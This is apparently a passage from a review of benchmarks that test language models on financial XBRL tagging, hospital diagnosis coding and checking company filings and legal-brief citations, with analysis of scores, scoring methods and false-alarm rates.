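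This is much easier than linking in *FinTagging*. There are 4 options instead of 200, the right one is always present, and the model has about eight marked figures to work from instead of one. The wrong options have the same data type as the right one and come from the same section of the accounts, but they needn't be its closest neighbours. Two experts who reviewed a sample found 5 per cent of the wrong options ambiguous, but the models still nearly always matched the companies' choice.

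Qian and colleagues then removed the options. The model sees four excerpts from different companies and has to pick the odd one out. Three report the same concept, and the fourth reports a similar one with the same data type and period type, such as profit among three figures for revenue. Scores ranged from 35.6 to 95.1 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. The low scores probably come from the seven of the 15 models that have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The strongest result suggests that some current models can tell many similar concepts apart when they have enough context. But the test uses only concepts that occur in all three languages, so it provides little evidence about the rare concepts that make up most of a taxonomy.

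The newer models also left figures out. Qian and colleagues named a concept and had each model select every matching figure in the same passages. The best model got the whole set exactly right 72 per cent of the time. When the eight strongest models had correctly recognised the concept from the four options, they still missed at least one figure in 27 to 42 per cent of cases. They might, for example, select this year's revenue and omit last year's. The team switched off step-by-step reasoning in the four models it accessed online, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are also the cheaper versions in their families. The results may therefore understate what the best models of 2026 can do.

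## Tests of coding real clinical notes

Unlike an accountant, who starts with a figure that needs a tag, a medical coder starts with a whole record and first has to work out which conditions in it need codes. Tests on hospital notes suggest that language models lose more points by missing conditions, or by coding ones they shouldn't, than by confusing similar codes.

### From a record to a list of codes

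In an American hospital, the coder reads the record and lists the conditions that doctors treated, tested or had to take into account during the stay. The principal diagnosis, the condition found to be the main reason for the admission, goes first because the insurer's payment depends heavily on it. The coder looks up each condition in ICD-10-CM's alphabetical index to get a provisional code, then checks it in the main list.

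Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Code Like Humans* why a coder needs both the main list and the index. The main list mentions sepsis 39 times, in several chapters. The index separates A22.7 (sepsis from anthrax) from T81.44 (sepsis after a procedure), but it doesn't always lead to a fully detailed code.

The official guidelines, which run to 115 pages, add further rules. Some codes cannot be used together, such as those for type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Others must follow a fixed order. For example, Alzheimer's disease comes before the dementia it causes. A symptom gets no separate code if a diagnosis on the list explains it. A professional coder needs about 30 minutes to code an average hospital stay.

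Suppose a 52-year-old man falls from a ladder in his garden and breaks his left wrist, a closed Colles' fracture. A surgeon fixes it with a plate. The man also has type 2 diabetes, for which he takes metformin, and stage 3a chronic kidney disease. The notes mention wrist pain and a suspected concussion, which a doctor ruled out. The coder would assign six codes:

| Code | What it records | A near miss |
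|---|---|---|
| S52.532A | Colles' fracture of the left radius, closed, in active treatment | S52.531A, the right radius |
| E11.22 | Type 2 diabetes with diabetic kidney disease | E11.9, no complications |
| N18.31 | Chronic kidney disease, stage 3a | N18.30, stage 3, unspecified |
| Z79.84 | Long-term use of oral diabetes drugs | Z79.4, long-term use of insulin |
| W11.XXXA | Fall from a ladder | W12.XXXA, fall from scaffolding |
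| Y92.017 | Garden of a single-family house | Y92.014, its driveway |

The fracture is the principal diagnosis. The wrist pain gets no code because the fracture explains it, and concussion gets no code because the man didn't have a concussion. If he comes back six weeks later for a routine check, the fracture code becomes S52.532D, with D for a later visit during normal healing. The coder also drops Y92.017, which belongs only to the first visit. Every near miss in the table is a valid code, so a look-up would accept all of them.

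### MedCode

Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026) tests models on whole hospital stays. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and its partner Protege collected 2,755 de-identified patient records, each with a discharge summary and supporting progress and consultation notes. Two certified coders independently coded every record, using a professional look-up tool but no AI, then resolved their disagreements. The models read the same records and list the principal and secondary diagnoses.

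On November 19, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with 63.6 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 59.1 and Gemini 4 Argon with 58.8. Later versions often did worse than earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.5, compared with 52.7 for GPT-5.1. One possible reason is that the models' coding habits changed. Shing and colleagues raised a model's F1 by more than 20 points just by describing the habits behind the answer key, so a newer model could know more medicine and still match these two coders less closely.

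It is not entirely clear what the percentage measures. Vals AI sorts results into codes the model got right, put in the wrong position (as principal instead of secondary, or the reverse) or missed. All three categories concern codes in the key, and Vals AI mentions no penalty for extra ones. If there is none, the score is a form of recall, and it favours a model that lists 40 codes over one that lists only the 15 it has good grounds for. Vals AI also doesn't report how well one coder working alone would match the agreed key, so it is hard to tell how far 64 per cent is from professional work.

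Because the records and the key are private, they are less likely to have leaked into training data. But outsiders cannot audit the key as Shing and colleagues' coders audited theirs, so they have to rely on the company's account.

Most of the models' errors were diagnoses that they missed completely. Even when Vals AI compared only the category, the first three characters of a code, the best models did poorly. They were good at common physical conditions such as high blood pressure and acute kidney failure, but weak on depression, mental health in general, and the chapter for circumstances such as a patient's history or long-term medication.

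### How many errors are near misses

Yuan and colleagues tested models on outpatient notes, which are much shorter, and instead emphasize near misses, which they found make up a substantial part of models' errors. Their looser scoring compares codes one or two steps up the ICD-10-CM tree. In the ladder example, S52.532D instead of S52.532A counts as a match one step up, because both become S52.532. The code for the wrong arm, S52.531A, matches only two steps up, where both codes become S52.53. A separate measure gives credit in proportion to how much of the path down the tree two codes share.

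The rise in score shows roughly how much of the shortfall comes from near misses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell 57 points short of a perfect score, and matching codes two levels up the hierarchy recovered 11 of those points, or 19 per cent. The same calculation works for two other tests that scored both full codes and categories.

| Test | Model | Full code | Broader match | Share of shortfall removed |
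|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, outpatient notes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.0 | 53.8 | 19% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, discharge summaries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.7 | 39.1 | 20% |
| Simmons and colleagues, inpatient notes | GPT-4 | 15.2 | 26.4 | 13% |

The second row comes from *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025). The third comes from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Extraction of International Classification of Diseases Codes* (Simmons, Takkavatakarn and colleagues, 2024) and measures agreement with a human coder instead of F1. On these figures, fine detail accounts for about a fifth of the shortfall at most. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in six older classifiers, which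 are programs trained to choose from a fixed set of codes. Only 9 to 11 per cent of the classifiers' errors were near misses.

Motzfeldt and colleagues found that their system often missed abbreviations ("Hx of CVA", a history of stroke), phrases such as "quit smoking", do-not-resuscitate orders, and drug names that imply a condition or long-term treatment. It also missed depression and anxiety. This fits the weak chapters in MedCode. A note about a heart attack mentions the heart repeatedly, but may refer to the patient's depression only once, in a list of medicines.

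On outpatient notes, Yuan and colleagues more often saw the opposite fault, with models adding codes for symptoms that a diagnosis already explained and for conditions that a doctor only suspected. One model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and gave the patient a diabetes code.

When the diagnosis is easy to find, the models' errors are mostly near misses. HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026), a trade site's summary of a journal article, describes a test on 90 charts from hand surgeons, whose patients had one of three operations, including carpal tunnel release. ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini got 91.5 per cent of the procedure codes right but only 23.9 per cent of the diagnosis codes. The most common diagnosis error was a wrong or missing side, such as G56.00 (carpal tunnel syndrome, unspecified limb) where the note supported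 G56.01 (right). Changing the style of prompt made no real difference, but telling the models to watch for the side helped. These models are old, so the 23.9 per cent is not a current figure.

### Checking a code against its relatives

Yuan and colleagues built a verification step to correct codes that are nearly right. For each code that a model proposes, a program collects the codes that share its parent or grandparent and those that the index links to it. This typically gives about 36 to 360 candidates out of 72,000 codes. A model then rereads the note and picks the candidate that fits best. In one case, the first model had coded pain in the right knee for a patient with pain in the left knee, and the verification step corrected it.

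The abstract reports an F1 gain of up to 16 points for Claude 3 Haiku, from 0.42 to 0.58. Nearly all of that gain came from fine-tuning the model on 67 coded notes. The check alone added 5.6 points to the original Haiku's score and 0.7 to the fine-tuned version's. It did not change the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 0.56 with a better prompt.

A better model gains less because the check also replaces some codes that are already right, and a better model has more of these to lose. For a rough calculation, suppose that a model proposes 100 codes, of which 56 are right and another 11 are wrong but have the right code among their relatives. When the right code was always on the full list of relatives, the checking model picked it 82 per cent of the time. At that rate, the check keeps 46 of the 56 right codes and repairs 9 of the 11 wrong ones, which makes 55, one fewer than before. To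 increase the number of right codes, the check would have to be right more than 56/67 of the time, or 84 per cent. For the original Haiku, which starts with fewer right codes, the threshold is about 77 per cent.

A perfect check would have raised Sonnet's score only to 0.66, because for the remaining errors the right code was not a relative of the proposed one. The check also cannot add a diagnosis that the first model overlooked, unless the missing code is a relative of another code on the list.

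The step also requires extra reading, since five proposed codes could bring in more than a thousand candidate descriptions. Yuan and colleagues found that a wider set of relatives is more likely to contain the right code but makes the choice harder, the same trade-off that limits retrieval.

### Reasoning before answering

Mustafa and colleagues compared five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with six other models on 1,500 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, 150 for each of ten common categories. They scored each answer at three levels of the tree. The reasoning models averaged an F1 of 0.26 for the category and 0.11 for the full code, compared with 0.22 and 0.09 for the other models.

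The reasoning models' advantage depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the best model at every level. The other four reasoning models averaged 0.08 on full codes, slightly below the models that answered directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.08 in its ordinary version and 0.04 in its "thinking" version, although DeepSeek's reasoning model scored higher than its ordinary one, 0.17 to 0.12.

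All the scores are low partly because the models saw only a list of medical terms that a program had extracted from each note. The list gave the number of times each term occurred and whether the note negated it. This saved money and space, but it is hard to tell from such a list which condition brought the patient to hospital.

MedCode allows a cleaner comparison because Vals AI ran several models on full records with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.1's score from 41.4 to 47.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 40.6 to 44.1. Claude Opus 4.6 gained less than a point while using about 13 times as many tokens. Motzfeldt and colleagues found that reasoning helped most when the model had to choose among many similar codes. When the only options were the correct codes, the model scored almost perfectly with or without reasoning, and the gap widened as the researchers added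 similar codes.

### Systems that follow a coder's routine

*Code Like Humans* divides the work into the steps that British coders learn. One model call marks passages in the note that may need a code. A search finds the ten closest index terms for each passage, and a second call picks among them. A third call checks the resulting codes against the guidelines for their chapter, and a fourth removes codes that exclude each other and puts the rest in order.

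Motzfeldt and colleagues tested the system on the MDACE charts against PLM-ICD, a 2022 classifier that many studies still use as a baseline. With about 1,000 permitted codes, the largest version of the new system had a micro-F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.48 for PLM-ICD. On macro-F1, which gives rare codes equal weight, the new system scored 0.28 and PLM-ICD scored 0.25. A medium-sized version's score fell from 0.38 to 0.32 when it had to choose from all 70,000 codes, which PLM-ICD cannot do. Both systems got the complete list of codes right for only 2 per cent of charts.

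PLM-ICD has an advantage because it was trained on records from the same hospital as the test and learned that hospital's habits. It scored only 0.25 on Yuan and colleagues' outpatient notes, where Sonnet with the same simple prompt scored 0.43. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders* (2026) reports that training language models in the same way narrows the gap but does not fully close it. Corti's *Introducing Symphony for Medical Coding* reports 0.58 on MDACE for a newer system, but that is the vendor's own figure, and several of Motzfeldt's team work at Corti.

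In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the *Code Like Humans* software with Claude Opus 4.6 on 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The software scored an F1 of 0.56 on rare codes, compared with 0.23 for PLM-ICD. On common codes, PLM-ICD scored slightly higher, 0.66 to 0.61.

On 153 summaries with an injury or an external cause, such as a fall from a ladder, the software's F1 on the injury and external cause codes was between 0.01 and 0.03. Its fixed sequence of searches could not find the codes for how and where an accident happened. Yock and colleagues then gave Opus 4.6 nine tools for consulting the official material in any order, and F1 on these codes rose to between 0.28 and 0.36. PLM-ICD, which doesn't look anything up, did about as well as Opus 4.6 with the tools on the rarer codes and better on the common ones.

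Depending on the type of code, between 66 and 86 per cent of the injury and accident codes that the models missed had never appeared in their searches. A wrong final letter, such as D for A, accounted for at most 3 per cent of the misses. In the ladder example, such a system would be far more likely to leave out W11.XXXA and Y92.017 than to confuse S52.532A with S52.532D.

The software in this experiment rejects any code that an earlier search has not returned, so, as in Yu's system, the model cannot submit an invented code. Still, 44 per cent of the codes that Opus 4.6 submitted, and 50 per cent of GPT-5.2's, did not match the hospital's. The model had looked up between 74 and 95 per cent of these mismatched codes, with their rules, in the official list before submitting them. Some may be for conditions that the hospital failed to code, as Searle and colleagues found in the older MIMIC records.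 The rest are valid codes wrongly applied, which a check against the official list cannot catch.

The mix of cases affects the overall score as much as the method does. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* reports that a model trained on 500,000 hospital episodes reached an F1 of 0.71 on unseen episodes. It scored 0.58 on the complex acute stays, which exclude routine kidney dialysis, a frequent treatment that is easy to code.

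### Models and professional coders on the same notes

MedCode and the MIMIC tests use professional codes as the answer key, so those codes score 100 per cent by definition. A fair comparison needs another human coder to code the same notes and be scored against the same key. The closest thing to this is Shing and colleagues' two sets of human codes for 110 outpatient notes. Claude Opus 4.8 probably matched the key less well than the second human set did, even when given a description of the coding habits.

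In an earlier direct comparison, Simmons and colleagues had one professional coder and six models code the same 50 inpatient notes. The coder assigned a median of 4 codes per note, while the models' medians ranged from 5 to 11. GPT-4 agreed with the coder most often, on 15 per cent of codes. Because the study used only one coder, it can't show how much a second professional would also have disagreed with that coder.

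AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, reports a Mount Sinai study in which models that looked up similar past cases before coding outperformed physicians, though physicians are not trained coders. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-week randomised trial with ten certified coders in Taiwan, in which AI suggestions shortened coding time without lowering accuracy. This result applies to coders using the tool, not to the model working alone.

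Clinicians can also judge a model's codes without an answer key. In *Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*, Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues wrote 200 fictitious emergency cases at Lausanne University Hospital and asked Meditron3-70B, an open medical model, for ICD-10 and SNOMED CT codes. Two doctors and three nurses rated the answers on a five-point scale. They found only 2 per cent acceptable for relevance and completeness, although they thought the model understood the question in 76 per cent of cases.

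The 2 per cent is hard to interpret because the cases described patients before admission, when the diagnosis may still be uncertain, and no human coder or other model attempted them. The raters also found no potential for harm in 98 per cent of the answers, so they evidently did not consider a poor code harmful in itself.

### Whether a near miss deserves credit

Many statistics are unaffected when a code has the right category but a wrong detail. A health department counting wrist fractures among men in their fifties gets the same total whether the codes are for the left or right wrist. For this purpose, scoring by category is appropriate, and strict scoring would make a model look worse than it is.

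Other near misses matter even for statistics. If a model gives I11.9 instead of I11.0, the patient is left out of a count of people with heart failure, though the codes differ only in the last character. Z88.0 (allergy to penicillin) and Z88.1 (allergy to other antibiotics) have the same parent, but a doctor who relies on the wrong one could prescribe a dangerous drug. Codes that are far apart in the tree can also have similar meanings. A22.7 and T81.44 both record sepsis, but they are in different chapters, so a model that confuses them gets no partial credit.

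The effect on payment is just as hard to predict from the tree. Many insurers pay hospitals a fixed amount per stay, set by a payment group that software works out mainly from the codes. Chen, Hsu and Chen chose 20 codes that tend to occur in expensive stays or account for a large total sum. They removed each one from the stays where it was a secondary diagnosis and ran the American grouping software again. Only 6 of the 20 removals changed the payment group in any stay. Removing acute kidney failure (N17.9) changed it in 3.6 per cent of 2,988 stays, and removing pneumonia caused by a ventilator (J95.851) changed it in none of 114. Most single errors of this kind would therefore cost the hospital nothing directly. But the experiment did not test swapping a code for its neighbour, or errors in the principal diagnosis, which are more likely to affect payment.

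Ordinary F1 counts a near miss as two errors, since the wrong code lowers precision and the missing correct code lowers recall. If a model gives five of the ladder patient's codes correctly but puts the fracture on the right arm, its F1 is 10/12, or 0.83. If it leaves out the fracture, its F1 is 10/11, or 0.91. This ranking seems perverse to a doctor, who would rather have the correct injury on the wrong arm than no injury. It makes more sense for billing, because a stay for surgery with no fracture listed would look incomplete to any reviewer, while the wrong-arm code, S52.531A, looks complete and may go through. Scoring two levels up the tree gives the wrong arm full marks.

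Some testers accept only a perfect list of codes. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* describes a study of 120 plastic surgery reports that counted a set of procedure codes as correct only if the whole set was right. This standard suits billing, because an insurer may reject a bill over one code, but it gives a list with one missing code the same score as a list with no correct codes.

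A hospital could instead weight each error by its likely cost and have a person check the records where errors would probably cost most. Chen, Hsu and Chen simulated this with PLM-ICD, using a cost measure based on the payment weights of the stays in which each code occurs. Checking the fifth of stays with the highest estimated cost reduced the total weighted error by 43 per cent. Checking the stays where the model was least confident reduced it by 19.7 per cent, no better than the 20 per cent from checking stays at random. Part of the advantage of selecting by cost arises because nearly the same measure was used to select the stays and score the result.

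## Tests of finding errors in filings and legal briefs

Auditors look for errors in company filings and law clerks look for them in legal briefs, much as hospitals do in the records they recheck. Researchers have started to test language models on this task. The model gets a finished document and has to identify the errors or work out the correct entries.

Some of these tests use errors that companies made in real filings, and others use errors that researchers planted. A real error gets into a test only if somebody has already found it. The others stay in the documents unlabelled, and a model that flags one of them loses points for a false alarm. When researchers plant the errors, they know where each one is and can measure how often a model finds each kind. But they also decide what the errors look like and how common they are, so a model that does well on the test may do worse on documents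 with few errors or different ones.

### Automatic rules for company filings

The rule that flags misuse of InterestExpense comes from XBRL US's Data Quality Committee. Each of the committee's rules is a small program that reports a particular fault in a filing. A rule needs only the company's files and the taxonomy, and it gives the same answer every time it runs on them.

Wang and colleagues built a test called FinAuditing from these messages. They collected 4,545 messages about filings by 372 companies between 2020 and 2024 and kept the nine most common kinds, which make up 60 per cent of the total.

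| Rule | What it flags | Messages | FinAuditing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQC_0099 | A figure on a main statement that is not part of any calculation | 386 | Concepts |
| DQC_0109 | Faulty tagging of concentration risk, such as dependence on a few customers | 217 | Concepts |
| DQC_0137 | A breakdown by place with only one place in it | 208 | Concepts |
| DQC_0081 | Items at the wrong level relative to each other, such as a total listed under its own part | 570 | Relations |
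| DQC_0001 | A breakdown with an entry that doesn't belong in it | 313 | Relations |
| DQC_0145 | A cash flow item under the wrong heading | 219 | Relations |
| DQC_0126 | A total that differs from the sum of its parts | 260 | Values |
| DQC_0015 | A negative value for a concept that should be positive | 368 | Values |
| DQC_0117 | A figure that differs from the sum of its breakdown | 202 | Values |

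The rule on negative values catches wrongly entered minus signs, an easy mistake to make. A cash flow statement shows an equipment purchase in brackets because money left the company. The XBRL concept already means a payment, so a $50 million purchase should be entered as positive 50 million. If the preparer copies the brackets as a minus sign, software will record a payment of minus $50 million. The rule needs only a list of concepts that should not be negative.

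### FinAuditing

Wang and colleagues retrieved 218 of the filings and kept only the statements with the errors. GPT-4o-mini turned the committee's messages into questions and answers, and people checked half of them. The resulting 1,102 items average about 34,000 tokens because an XBRL statement includes all its tags, links and labels. Thirteen models from 2025 or earlier answered the questions without tools.

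| Task | Items | What the model has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 330 | List the concepts in a statement that are wrong | 12.4% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Relations | 440 | Name the kind of error in the link between two given concepts | 91.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Values | 332 | Give the reported value of a concept and the value it should have | 13.9% (Fin-o1-14B) |

The figure for concepts is a hit rate, the share of items for which the model's first 20 answers include at least one wrong concept. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 41 of the 330 items.

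The three results are not comparable. In the relations task, the model is given two concepts and told that the relation between them is wrong. It only has to choose one of three labels defined in the prompt: a parent and child the wrong way round, a child under an unsuitable parent, or an invalid entry in a breakdown. GPT-4o's score of 91.8 per cent shows that it can classify errors someone else has found. Even so, eight of the 13 models scored below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Most did worst on invalid entries in breakdowns, although these should be the easiest to recognise. In the US GAAP taxonomy, the name of a breakdown ends in "Axis" and the name of an entry ends in "Member", so the two names are almost enough to identify the error.

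The concepts task resembles an auditor's work in that the model has to find the problem itself, but the errors it has to find are seldom term confusions. Almost half of the messages behind the task, 386 of 811, concern figures that the company left out of its calculation files. The tags on such figures may be right, so a model could correctly conclude that every tag fits its definition and still be marked wrong. The 12.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence about how well models notice a tag with the wrong meaning. Wang and colleagues do describe one term confusion, in which a filing used CashAndCashEquivalentsAtCarryingValue where only Cash was allowed, and models often failed to flag it.

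In the values task, most models could find the number the company had reported but could not calculate the correct one. Calculation errors made up 70 to 83 per cent of most models' failures. The task measures how well a model can follow the structure of a filing. The messages from the committee's program already contain both the reported and correct values, so a company that wants to catch these errors can run the rules instead.

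### Zero scores and the output limit

Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Fin-o1-14B, scored exactly zero on both concepts and relations. Picking one of the three relation labels at random would get about 147 of the 440 items right, so poor knowledge can't explain the zero on relations. The two models must have produced almost nothing that the scoring program could accept as an answer.

A likely cause is that Wang and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Qwen3-32B normally reasons at length before it answers, and Fin-o1-14B is a finance model trained to do the same. Both may have reached the limit before finishing, as some models may have done in LegalCiteBench.

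Results on the values task support this explanation. Fin-o1-14B scored highest of the 13 models there, although 71 per cent of its answers were not in the required form. If that is a share of all 332 items, the model gave about 96 usable answers and got 46 of them right, or nearly half. A model that can do this could probably choose the correct label out of three at least some of the time.

However, Fin-R1, another finance model trained to reason, scored 33 per cent on relations under the same limit. The answer format may also have mattered, since a language model graded the values task and may have accepted answers that a strict comparison of labels would reject. Repeating the test with a limit of several thousand tokens would show which explanation is right. Until then, the two zeros are weak evidence of how well the models grasp accounting, though Wang and colleagues take Fin-o1-14B's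 failure as a sign that training on financial text is not enough.

### Auditing with tools

The auditing part of *Herculean*, as revised in October 2026, removes some of these obstacles. It has 67 cases from 50 filings, which the team found through the Data Quality Committee's messages. The team did not reuse any FinAuditing items, and the models never see the messages. Each case is similar to the values task. The model gets a filing, a concept and a period, and has to submit the reported value and the value that would make the filing consistent.

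The model uses tools to query the filing instead of receiving 34,000 tokens of XBRL at once. It can search for a concept, retrieve the reported figures, read the official definition, and follow the calculation links and breakdowns. It has up to 25 turns and 50 tool calls for each case, and each response can be up to 8,000 tokens long.

A model needs software around it to pass on its tool calls, return the results and determine when to stop. The team combined six models with five such programs, from the minimal loop ReAct to full products such as Claude Code and Codex. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which both values were right.

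| Model | ReAct | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 44 | 45 | 44 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29 | 26 | 33 | 33 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 | 17 | 42 | 37 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 55 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28 | 14 | 28 | 31 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29 | 25 | 29 | 29 | 29 |

The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, scored 54.7 per cent. It beat the same model in OpenClaw by 2 percentage points, or a little over one case out of 67, so the difference may not mean much.

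DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy ranged from 15.9 per cent in ReAct to 46.8 per cent in OpenClaw. Most of this gap comes from cases in which the model never submitted a valid answer, which happened 59 per cent of the time in ReAct and 41 per cent in Claude Code, but less than 2 per cent in Codex and OpenClaw. Among cases with a valid answer, accuracy was about 39 per cent in ReAct, 29 in Claude Code, 42 in Codex, 44 in Hermes and 47 in OpenClaw, which narrows the range from 31 points to 18. A published score for "DeepSeek-V3.2" would therefore depend heavily on how often the software got the model to submit a valid answer.

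The models made errors in finding the reported value in at most 3.5 per cent of cases. Their usual error was again a wrong calculation.

Oddly, Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did about as well as GPT-5.4. The mix of cases may explain part of this. In FinAuditing, 368 of the 830 messages behind the values task concern negative values, where the right answer is usually the same number without the minus sign. If the 67 cases had the same mix, a program that only removed minus signs would score about 44 per cent, which is higher than the scores of two thirds of the combinations in the table.

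The best score here is about four times the best on FinAuditing's values task. The tools may explain much of the difference, but the models are also newer, the cases are different and the output limit is far higher. Because the cases come from filings with known faults, the test provides little evidence of how often a model would wrongly change a correct figure.

### Planted errors in legal briefs

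In law, Liu and colleagues planted the errors themselves. Their test lets models look cases up, whereas the verification tasks in LegalCiteBench had models judge citations from memory. They collected 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They cut these into passages, sampled 1,000 passages and planted errors in half of them. The errors are of five types, modelled on mistakes that judges have complained about. The last column gives the share of each type that GPT-5 found when it worked as an agent with search tools.

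| Error | Original | Altered version | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 100% |
| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 | *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 97% |
| Wrong pincite | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 | 18% |
| Altered quotation | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" | 83% |
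| Misstated holding | "These rules" can't support a claim | "Any private policies" can't support it | 84% |

A holding is the legal point that a court decided. Misstated holdings are hard to plant convincingly, so Liu and colleagues added 300 answers from an earlier study that had asked language models for the main holding of a case. They checked each answer in Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The other 258 make up most of the 416 misstated holdings in the full set, LePhantomCite.

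Each of these 300 items is a single sentence followed by "See" and a citation. An agent that flagged every item without looking anything up would be right 86 per cent of the time. GPT-5 spent much of its effort searching the opinions, but this imbalance may partly explain its 84 per cent on misstated holdings.

The agent can look up a citation in CourtListener, open the opinion and search it, and search the web. After each step it updates a list of the citations, quotations and holdings in the passage, marking each as correct, false or undecided. It has 30 steps per passage. On 390 passages set aside for testing, GPT-5 had a recall of 82.8 per cent, a precision of 47.6 per cent and an F1 of 60.5. Without the tools, its recall was 63.1 per cent and its F1 was 51.1. The next best agent, Qwen3.5-27B, had an F1 of 38.0.

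The recall may be somewhat too high. Weighting the five rates in the table by how often each type occurs in the full set gives an average of about 78 per cent. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues count a flagged piece of text as a hit if it contains a planted error or is part of one. An agent that flags two halves of the same altered quotation could get two hits for one error.

Every model did poorly at finding wrong pincites, mainly because free databases usually lack the page numbers of the printed reporters. The best result was 25.5 per cent, by Qwen3.5-27B. Some of GPT-5's other misses were avoidable. It used up its 30 steps on more than a third of the passages, and in 32 per cent of them it looked up the same citation more than once. The agent might reach a higher F1 with the same model if it managed its steps better.

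When Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found that some identified real mistakes in the original briefs. They list 17 such mistakes, including *Fuentes v. Shervin* for *Fuentes v. Shevin* and 587 U.S. 460 for 567 U.S. 460. One of the 17, "so theoretical and broad" for "so abstract and sweeping", is so similar to the planted quotations that it may be a planted error that was missing its label.

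They then corrected the answer key, which was reasonable but slightly favours GPT-5. The new key gives credit for real mistakes that GPT-5 noticed, but a real mistake that another model noticed and GPT-5 missed still counts as a false alarm.

### False alarms when errors are rare

A precision of 47.6 per cent means that a little over half of GPT-5's flags were wrong. The proportion would be much higher in ordinary use, where bad citations are rarer than in LePhantomCite, which has 1,107 among its 4,499 citations, or about one in four. With fewer bad citations, there are fewer errors to find and more sound citations to flag by mistake.

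If b is the share of citations that are bad, r the recall, and f the number of false alarms for each sound citation, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Liu and colleagues don't report f for sound citations in general, but it can be estimated. Out of 1,000 citations with the same mix as LePhantomCite, 246 would be bad and 754 sound. With a recall of 82.8 per cent, GPT-5 would find 204 of the bad ones. If those are 47.6 per cent of its flags, it raises 428 flags, of which 224 are false, or about 0.3 for each sound citation. The share of sound citations it wrongly flags may be lower than 30 per cent, because the agent can flag a citation, its quotation and the holding separately.

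The table shows what happens per 1,000 citations if r and f stay the same and only the share of bad citations changes.

| Bad citations | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (LePhantomCite) | 204 | 224 | 48% |
| 10% | 83 | 268 | 24% |
| 5% | 41 | 283 | 13% |
| 1% | 8 | 295 | 3% |

For a brief drafted by AI, a share between 5 and 10 per cent is plausible. GPT-5.1 invented or misnamed 6.57 per cent of its citations in the drafting experiment, and misstated holdings would add to that. For a brief that a careful lawyer wrote without AI, the bottom row is probably closer. The false-alarm rate could also be different in real briefs. The 300 added statements, most of them wrong, may make GPT-5's precision look better than it would be on briefs alone.

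The agent can still be useful despite its low precision. If 10 per cent of 1,000 citations were wrong, a lawyer who rechecked only the flagged passages would review about 350 flags and find 83 of the 100 errors. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, while a fabricated case can lead to sanctions. But 17 errors would remain, so it would be dangerous to treat every unflagged citation as checked. Correcting every flagged citation automatically would be worse, because it would damage sound citations. The verification step that Yuan and colleagues tried on medical codes similarly replaced some that were already right.

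A plain program that looks up each citation in CourtListener and compares the case name may do better than an agent at finding invented and misnamed cases. Of the 27,949 distinct citations in the original briefs, 2,854 were not in CourtListener, so the program would wrongly flag about 10 per cent of real citations. If 66 out of 1,000 citations were invented or misnamed, it should find nearly all of them and raise about 95 false alarms, for a precision of about 41 per cent. A person with a Westlaw subscription could then quickly rule out the false alarms. Some models apply a similar rule without being told to. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66 per cent of the real citations in the test that were missing from CourtListener. GPT-5, which more often looked for other evidence, flagged 24 per cent.

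### Errors that a program can find

Most of the errors in these tests don't require a language model, provided that the official data are complete and open.

| Error | What can find it |
|---|---|
| Wrong sign, or a total that differs from its parts | A rule applied to the filing's own data |
| Entry in a breakdown where it doesn't belong | A rule that consults the taxonomy |
| Case that doesn't exist or has another name | A look-up in a complete database |
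| Altered quotation | A text search in the opinion |
| Wrong pincite for a quotation | A text search in a copy with page numbers |
| Right figure under a similar but wrong tag | Reading the notes to the accounts |
| Misstated holding | Reading the opinion |

GPT-5 found 83 per cent of the altered quotations, but a program with the text of the opinion could find essentially all of them by comparing the words. It would have to allow for legitimate changes, such as omissions marked with dots, and some cases would still be borderline. Liu and colleagues decided not to penalise models either way for differences such as "fact checking" versus "factchecking".

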